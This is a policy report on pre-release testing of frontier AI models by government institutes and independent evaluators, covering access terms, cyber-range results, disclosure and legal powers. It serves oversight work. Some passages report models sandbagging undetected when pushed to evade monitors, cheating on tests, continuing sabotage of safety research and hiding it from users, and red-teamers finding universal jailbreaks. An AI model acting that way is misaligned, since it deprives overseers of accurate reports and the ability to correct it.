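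Pressure can get a company to join, but it is less effective at getting it to cooperate fully. A reluctant developer can deliver its model a few days before launch, leave the safeguards on and answer questions slowly without breaking a voluntary agreement.

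## Setting the terms of access to an unreleased model

A developer's promise to allow testing means little until both sides agree on the terms of access, because each term affects what the testers can conclude.

### What each kind of access can show

With ordinary query access, testers send prompts to the model and read its answers, as a customer would. This can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it is unable to, because a harmless answer may only mean that the model refused or that the prompt was poor.

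Testers who have a version of the model without safeguards can largely rule out refusal as the reason it fails a task. For example, OpenAI gave the nonprofit SecureBio several versions of one model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Some had all the protections planned for the public version. In another, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous biology requests, and left only the refusals trained into the model. Another had neither protection.

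SecureBio asked for help getting past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The fully protected versions refused every request. The version without classifiers refused only 2.1 percent, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused them all. Someone who tested only the public version would have seen every request refused and missed that the model itself had almost stopped refusing. The model's own refusals matter if a user gets around the classifiers, or if OpenAI switches them off for customers it trusts.

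Many frontier models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but developers often hide the full text from customers. Reading it helps testers understand why a model failed, and can reveal that the model recognised a test, cheated or did badly on purpose. For a pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning.

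However, a model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. A transcript with no sign of cheating therefore proves less than it used to, though an admission of cheating is still strong evidence.

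Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) can bring out abilities that prompting does not, so testers who can't do it may underestimate what a determined user could get from the model. This matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights or offer fine-tuning to customers. The developer can run this training on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand over the model.

Testers who hold the weights can run the model themselves, keep their questions from the developer and examine the model's internal workings for backdoors. Without the weights, they largely have to trust that they are testing the model they asked for. But access to the weights is the hardest kind to justify for routine tests because of the security it requires.

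Evaluators need documents as well as access to the model to answer some questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated AI research, it used unpublished material, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR lists this material in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reviewer with only the published text could check whether the argument made sense, but not whether the company had left out unfavorable evidence.

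Training records help testers interpret good scores, because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training. Outside testers need to know which tests of the model's behaviour the developer built after training. OpenAI clarified this for GPT-6 Astra by amending the system card six days after the model's release.

Ideally, testers get an early version of a model as well as a near-final one, so that they can start sooner. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside testers both versions of its o3 model. In 2026, the UK institute's experts tested GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test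 the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Testers also need enough queries, because a model that can do something may not do it every time. The AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3, testers would miss the ability 70 percent of the time if they made one attempt, 34 percent if they made three, and 4 percent if they made nine.

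### The UK institute's test of two Astra models

In December 2026 the UK institute published a test that depended on several of these terms. It used Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, in which a model tries to attack the simulated computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A model has to discover its own route in Zero Energy, whereas the testers planted a weak route in The Last Ones for models to find.

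AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. The models worked without human help or internet access. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the overall result, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds times and costs.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
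| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of using the model | $168 | $429 | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra seems reliable, at least on this network, because twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less conclusive, because the institute thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

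At the median prices, the 23 successful runs came to roughly $6,700, far less than the cost of five months of skilled work on the range. But a tight usage limit would have changed the result. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 70 million would have stopped at least half of the model's runs before they succeeded.

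The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released the model on November 17, and published its findings two weeks after the release. It is less clear whether the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, because press accounts do not date those runs. The institute built its harder ranges after reporting on The Last Ones in April, and Zero Energy took five months to build, so that range was probably not ready before GPT-6 Astra's release.

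A configuration error gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than the testers had intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect began like an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-protected network from inside it, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed.

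The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. To repeat the test on the same models, it would need OpenAI to give it access to the safeguards-off versions again.

With safeguards on, the same test could not have measured the models' full ability. If a model had failed, the testers might not have known whether it lacked the skill or its safeguards had stopped it. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could both have failed and looked equally harmless. The institute also could not have used such failures to judge whether OpenAI was right to rate both Astra models "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its risk framework. The institute concluded that its actual results supported the rating.

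The test also can't measure how well the public version's safeguards work. According to Thesis9, OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The results are most relevant to the approved security specialists who get a version with fewer refusals, and to anyone who gets past the safeguards.

Real networks might be harder or easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. Zorz notes that better software around the models, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved their results. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

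### Why testers need weeks

The institute could run this test in four days because it had already built the range. It must also have made several attempts at once, since the 12 runs add up to more than four days. A tester making one attempt at a time with GPT-6 Astra would have finished only about two in four days. Running attempts in parallel requires several copies of the range and a developer that permits heavy use.

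Some preparation has to wait until testers have the model. They need to connect it to their tools, find out which prompts and settings suit it, and check whether early failures come from the model or the test. Developers can speed this up. For example, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out GPT-6.2 Astra's full ability, though SecureBio chose its own methods.

After the runs, staff have to work out what the model did. Twelve median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra total almost 900 million tokens. Much of that is probably text the model read repeatedly, but the rest is still far more than a team could read in a few days. Testers can use other models to search the transcripts for signs of cheating or unexpected behaviour, but people have to check what these searches find. If a run is invalid, staff have to repeat it.

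Retesting after a fix can take longer than the original test. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and reported its first findings, including the missing refusals, four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. With classifiers off, the new version refused every request in the DNA-screening test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, a week after receiving the updated versions and four days before release.

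If OpenAI had given access only ten days before release and each step had taken as long as it did, the updated version would have arrived a day after launch. Unless it had worked faster, OpenAI would have had to postpone the release or launch without a retest.

The table below shows how long some recent tests lasted.

| Testers | What they tested | Time |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 4 days |
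| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra's biology abilities and safeguards | 18 days, including a retest |
| METR | Risks from AI agents inside four developers | 4 weeks |

These periods are not directly comparable. The British figure covers a single test that was ready in advance, while SecureBio's covers several kinds of test and the writing of its report. METR's pilot was not a test of one model before a launch.

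In 2025, METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, less than it had for the earlier o1. It expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR had also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour, which is a reason to spend longer reviewing transcripts. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

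As METR's complaint suggests, testers who run out of time are likely to miss some of a model's abilities and some of the ways around its safeguards. Both mistakes make the model look safer than it is. A developer that wants to launch soon therefore has little reason to offer more time, unless it expects the testers to find something it would rather fix before launch.

### What developers want in return

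Evaluators that work with several rival developers have to convince each one that its secrets are safe. METR published its general approach to confidentiality in February 2026.

Developers may also want to control the environment in which testers use the model. When its own staff worked with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access and monitored all use with software, with people on call to stop it if necessary. Monitoring could help prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But if a developer monitored outside testers this way, it would see their questions, which the UK institute does not want developers to log. As a compromise, automated monitors could raise an alarm without storing the text.

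The US center's agreements allow testing in classified settings, which protects the model well but limits participation to people with security clearance. The findings may also be classified, in which case many of the developer's engineers could not find out why their model had failed.

Restricting access to a list of named staff, as the UK institute does, reduces the chance of a leak, but a specialist who isn't on the list can't help interpret a strange result.

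A developer usually wants to see the testers' report before it is published, so that it can correct mistakes and point out details that would help attackers or competitors. A right to comment does little harm if it comes with a deadline. A right to delay publication is more serious, because customers may use a model for months before they learn about a problem. A veto would let the developer suppress any finding it disliked.

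Redaction keeps most of a report public, but readers can't judge how important the missing material is. Testers can help by describing what was removed. In its early 2026 pilot, METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, no participating company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

METR was even more open about its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report (METR, 2026). Both include an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two versions.

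Good publication terms with a developer don't guarantee publication if the government itself wants secrecy, as the US center's pause in publishing showed. There is no public sign that developers asked for it.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some private evaluators continuing access. According to Anthropic's October post *An update on independent evaluators*, six METR staff have access similar to that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

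OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. METR's terms at Anthropic seem more generous, particularly on access. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so it depends less on one evaluator's methods and judgement.

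According to METR, one of its evaluators spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers might never see such systems if their only access was to a model shortly before its release.

The first results from METR's new access are mixed. In its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also published its view that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a criticism that a company with a veto might well have blocked. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders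 can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

These arrangements give evaluators more access than any government is known to have. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but no public account describes British or American officials having ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. Embedded evaluators can keep working between releases and, depending on their scope, study how a company uses its own models. They can also notice problems with models the company never intends to release.

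Governments still have some advantages over private evaluators, which depend on the developer's continued consent. Governments can use classified information and, in the EU, have a legal right of access. METR also works inside both companies, so its judgement now has a lot of influence in a small field.

A government that negotiated similar access would need enough people to use it. Six embedded staff would take up nearly a fifth of the 33 posts the US center could afford in 2026, and they would cover only one developer.

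## Checking which models were tested before release and what changed

An agreement shows that a developer is willing to have models tested, but not which models a government tested or whether the results changed anything. Outsiders have to work that out from the testing bodies' publications and from system cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safeguards.

### Five measures of participation

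| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developers signed | Frontier developers with a testing agreement | A developer can sign and still submit few models |
| Releases tested | Major releases a government tested, out of all major releases | A secret test looks like a missing one |
| Testing finished before release | Tests, including retests of fixes, that ended by the release date | Developers often release a model in stages |
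| Depth of access | Model versions, reasoning, safeguard details and time given to testers | Developers may describe access only in general terms |
| Findings acted on | Problems the developer fixed and the testers then rechecked | An announced fix may not work |

The number of developers that have signed agreements is the easiest measure of participation to find and the least informative. Five of the six large American developers, all except Meta, have announced agreements with the US center. When Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that every major American lab now took part in testing, but a month later officials were still pressing Meta to join.

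The share of releases tested is more useful, but secrecy usually means it can only be given as a range. If public evidence shows that T of N major releases were tested, and there is no information about another U, the true share is between T/N and (T + U)/N.

Release dates can also be ambiguous. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026. The general release followed on July 9. A test that ended on July 1 would have finished before the general release but after the trusted organisations had access.

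### Fourteen releases compared

In the table below, "not disclosed" means that neither the developer nor a testing body appears to have published the detail. A government may still have tested the model.

| Release | Government tester | Before or after release | What it tested | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
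| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | UK institute, US center | Before | Cyber, biology, chemistry, safeguards | OpenAI was fixing a jailbreak at launch |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek, August 2025) | US center | After | Abilities, security, censorship | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | UK institute | Before | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
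| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | UK institute | Apparently before; newer version after | Cyber | Limited release; link to the test not disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | UK institute, US center | Before | Cyber; UK also tested safeguards | OpenAI fixed a jailbreak; UK could not confirm the fix |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | UK institute, US center | UK before; US after, possibly also before | UK: cyber, safeguards, alignment, monitorability; US: safeguards | New classifier, after a report by Amazon researchers |
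| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | US center, UK institute | After | General abilities, cyber | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, July 2026) | UK institute; US center not disclosed | Before | Cyber, safeguards, sabotage, monitorability | OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google, July 2026) | US government; body not disclosed | Access before | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
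| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Not disclosed; UK reportedly had no early access to Mythos 5.1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | UK institute | Before | Cyber, though possibly at a later date | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | UK institute | Before | Cyber | Not disclosed |

Monitorability means how easily a person or program can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

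A government had access to at least nine of the twelve American releases in the table before launch, which puts the share between 75 and 100 percent. The share across all major releases is probably lower, because the table over-represents models with detailed public records. The evidence of access to Mythos Preview is indirect and comes from press reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the UK institute could not test before launch.

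The UK institute had early access to eight of the nine models. Public documents clearly name the US center as a pre-release tester of only two, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Llama 4 and Grok 4 came out before Meta or xAI agreed to US testing, so the lack of clear public evidence that the center tested them reveals little about either company's current participation.

Governments tested the two Chinese models, which are open-weight, only after release. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Such tests help governments judge how soon dangerous abilities will become widely available.

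The clearest changes after government findings involve OpenAI's models, and all of them concern jailbreaks. A developer can often block a known jailbreak within days, but removing a dangerous ability from the model itself would probably take much longer and could make the model worse at legitimate work.

### What the published totals hide

NIST announced in May 2026 that the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it didn't name the models, so the share of releases tested is unclear. If American developers release 20 major models a year, as in the earlier staffing example, they released about 33 in the 20 months between the center's first agreements and the announcement. Forty evaluations would be enough to test each of those models once. If each model tested received three evaluations, perhaps on cyber, biology and safeguards, the 40 would cover only 13 models, or about 40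 percent. Any evaluations of Chinese models would reduce that share further.

A single model can be tested more than once. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the UK institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month after the model's launch. The newer version completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the first version. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. This retest would add at least one to a count of evaluations without changing a count of models.

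The number of tests depends heavily on what is counted. In July 2026, the UK institute ran seven models on two simulated networks, making 122 attempts in four days, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That could count as one exercise, seven models, up to 14 combinations of model and network, or 122 attempts.

The UK institute's total of over 30 models is not comparable with the American total, which counts evaluations. Neither total shows how many tests finished before release or led to a fix.

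Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the UK institute's hardest short cyber tasks in an April test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, lists GPT-5.5's score on the institute's expert-level tasks as 85.0 percent. The institute may have changed the tasks or the test settings in between, so anyone tracking progress should compare models within the same set of results.

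### Why the US center is missing from recent system cards

Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding vulnerabilities but credit the US center with none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has four sections on the UK institute's tests and none on the US center's. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes the UK institute's tests in several areas and does not mention the US center.

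Still, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the US center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the safeguards were that strong, the center may have found no vulnerability for the company to list. But Anthropic had an interest in reporting praise, since it was bringing back models it had suspended because of US export controls, and the center has not published its own account.

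The US center may also have reported findings in secret. NIST says government experts regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security. A developer could learn about a flaw from a classified briefing and fix it without being allowed to describe it publicly.

The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 had separate sections on cyber tests by the US center and the UK institute. The July card for GPT-5.6 had no US section, after officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments. The officials may also have wanted developers to keep quiet, though there is no public evidence that they asked them to.

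Alternatively, the two bodies may have concentrated on different work. The UK institute puts a lot of effort into breaking safeguards, which reveals specific flaws that a developer can list. The US center often receives models with reduced safeguards, so it may have spent more of its time measuring what models can do with their safeguards off, which produces scores instead.

The UK institute's larger staff could also have found more. But secrecy seems to better explain why the center disappeared from OpenAI's cards, because the staffing gap already existed when the GPT-5.5 card came out. The center's hidden findings may still have been less useful than the British ones.

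For each test, the center could at least publish the model's name, the dates, the subjects covered and whether the developer changed anything. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart set a precedent in late 2024, when they published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### How British testers changed GPT-5.6's safeguards

GPT-5.6 is a well-documented case of government findings leading to changes before general release. The UK institute tested the model in rounds, looking for jailbreaks, then attacking again after OpenAI changed its safeguards in response.

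OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its safety policies and the reasoning of the separate model that checks conversations for danger. The testers could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each request. This information, which a real attacker would not have, let the testers look for weak points much more systematically.

They found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it. Based on public benchmarks, the jailbreaks didn't seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. A jailbreak that did would be much less useful to an attacker.

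By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, and those attacks had become harder to carry out. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI published better evidence for a fix it made after its own automated search for jailbreaks. It tested the best attack from that search on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of them, almost the same as the 83.6 percent it solved without the jailbreak. With OpenAI's early safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0 percent of the time, and after further changes it never did. The company gave no comparable figures for the British jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how completely it blocked them.

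OpenAI has not described any specific change that resulted from the institute's other tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also tried to cheat in 12 percent of samples from the institute's cyber tests, and one attempt set off a security alert in the institute's systems.

In another test, the institute placed the model in situations where sabotage of AI safety research had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage about 1 percent of the time, and in 76 percent of those cases it did not tell the user. These results may have influenced OpenAI's decisions about safeguards or release, but the company did not explain how.

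### How Mythos 5.1 launched without a British test

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had access. Anthropic did not publicly explain why.

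The Financial Times called Mythos 5.1 the first major model kept from the institute before launch. That is doubtful, because as of April 2024 OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their upcoming models either. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claims only that it was the first Anthropic model withheld.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes outside testing by private evaluators. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce known cyberattacks. It found no universal jailbreak.

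The lack of a UK test may have mattered more for monitorability, which the UK institute had examined in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, so a second opinion from the institute would have been especially useful.

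Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the UK institute has more capacity than the US center. If American tests replace British ones, models could get less scrutiny. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, expected more such cases because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

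Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had checked them, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). This request was a direct attempt to delay British access, whether or not American officials also used the trusted-partner rules in the June order. It is unclear whether they had made a similar request before Mythos 5.1 came out. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on September 25 that Anthropic had, for the second time in a month, declined to submit a model.

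On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release the following month, so the arrangement has worked for at least one OpenAI model.

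## Legal powers to demand access or stop a release

British testers nearly lost their early access to American models in September 2026 and kept it through negotiation, because no British law entitles them to it. A government could legislate for four powers over frontier models: to demand information, such as test results and incident reports; to demand access, so that its own staff or experts can test the model; to require changes, such as stronger safeguards; and to block a release or withdraw a model already on the market.

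A government that can only demand information has to rely on the developer's own tests. Even a government that can block a release may have to rely on someone else's evidence to decide whether to do so if it has no right to test the model.

| | Information | Access for testing | Changes | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no approval before release |
| US federal government | No specific law | No | No specific law | Export controls, on a disputed legal basis |
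| UK | No specific law | No | No specific law | No specific law |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before a public launch |
| California, New York, Illinois | Yes | No | Limited | No |

### What the EU can order

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission all four powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

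Enforcement normally begins with Article 91, which lets the Commission request the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, where the two can try to settle the matter informally.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after its scientific panel has issued a formal warning. It must consult a board of national representatives but does not need the board's consent.

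The Commission can then request access through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to support a request for a version of the model without safeguards or for fine-tuning. But the article mentions neither of these nor the model's weights, so a developer could dispute such a request. The AI Office can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel.

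Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own remedy, the Commission can make that remedy binding instead.

The Act calls all of these "requests", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers that ignore them, supply misleading information or break their other duties under the Act. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay up to €1.2 billion. The Commission has to show intent or negligence and let the company respond to its preliminary findings. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

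Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would delay many rules for high-risk AI systems but not these powers. The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation, order for access or fine under them so far.

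A developer that has met its duties can launch a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to approve it. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which most large developers signed in 2025, companies send the AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time of release. The AI Office could use this report to decide whether to investigate, but the model might be public for weeks or months before an evaluation ended. Meta refused to sign the code but is still subject to the Act's duties and fines.

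It is unclear how far Article 92 of the EU AI Act applies before a launch, since most of the Act's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market. A developer that disliked an order could keep the model out of the EU. US restrictions on foreign access could also hinder an evaluation, because they can apply to European officials as well as customers.

### How Washington took Mythos and Fable offline

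No federal statute requires developers to submit models for testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies training the largest models to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Trump administration used export law when it sought to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

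According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave users unrestricted help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company now needs a licence for certain exports.

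The letter covered access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He noted in the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, 18 days after the first letter. By then Anthropic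 had added safeguards. The administration had therefore obtained changes to a model and a promise about future releases by using a power to block access, though it had no specific power to demand either.

The US center had little part in this. Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials after the first weekend. But Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. The center's tests of Anthropic's safeguards may still have helped officials justify lifting the controls. Other agencies may have had even less say. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

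### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing that this could happen, but found no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person.

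The larger difficulty is that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer may not have received an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code. The export bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is generally not an export, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

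The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the finished software. The deemed-export rules don't cover finished software, even though its source code can be worked out in this way.

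The order had a firmer basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But an order limited to those employees would have left the public models running.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court is less likely to settle the question. The next company to receive such a letter may therefore face the same uncertainty, and would lose sales while waiting for a ruling.

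### The delay to GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. After OpenAI previewed the model to the government, officials asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and it agreed. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such an arrangement to become "the long-term default".

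On July 8, news broke that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day, after a 13-day delay. No law or formal order required the delay, and officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework under the June executive order. Transformer found that the US center was only marginally involved in this decision too.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing. The government decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. Anthropic had just lost access to its whole market, so a request to OpenAI from the same administration carried an implied threat. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on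 the day of the limited launch, calling the voluntary scheme an involuntary licensing or preapproval regime in practice.

The administration says participation is voluntary. Its June order states that it does not require a licence or clearance for new models, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order does not formally impose obligations on developers. On this view, the department acted separately against Anthropic, using its existing powers to address a particular security problem, and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to a request.

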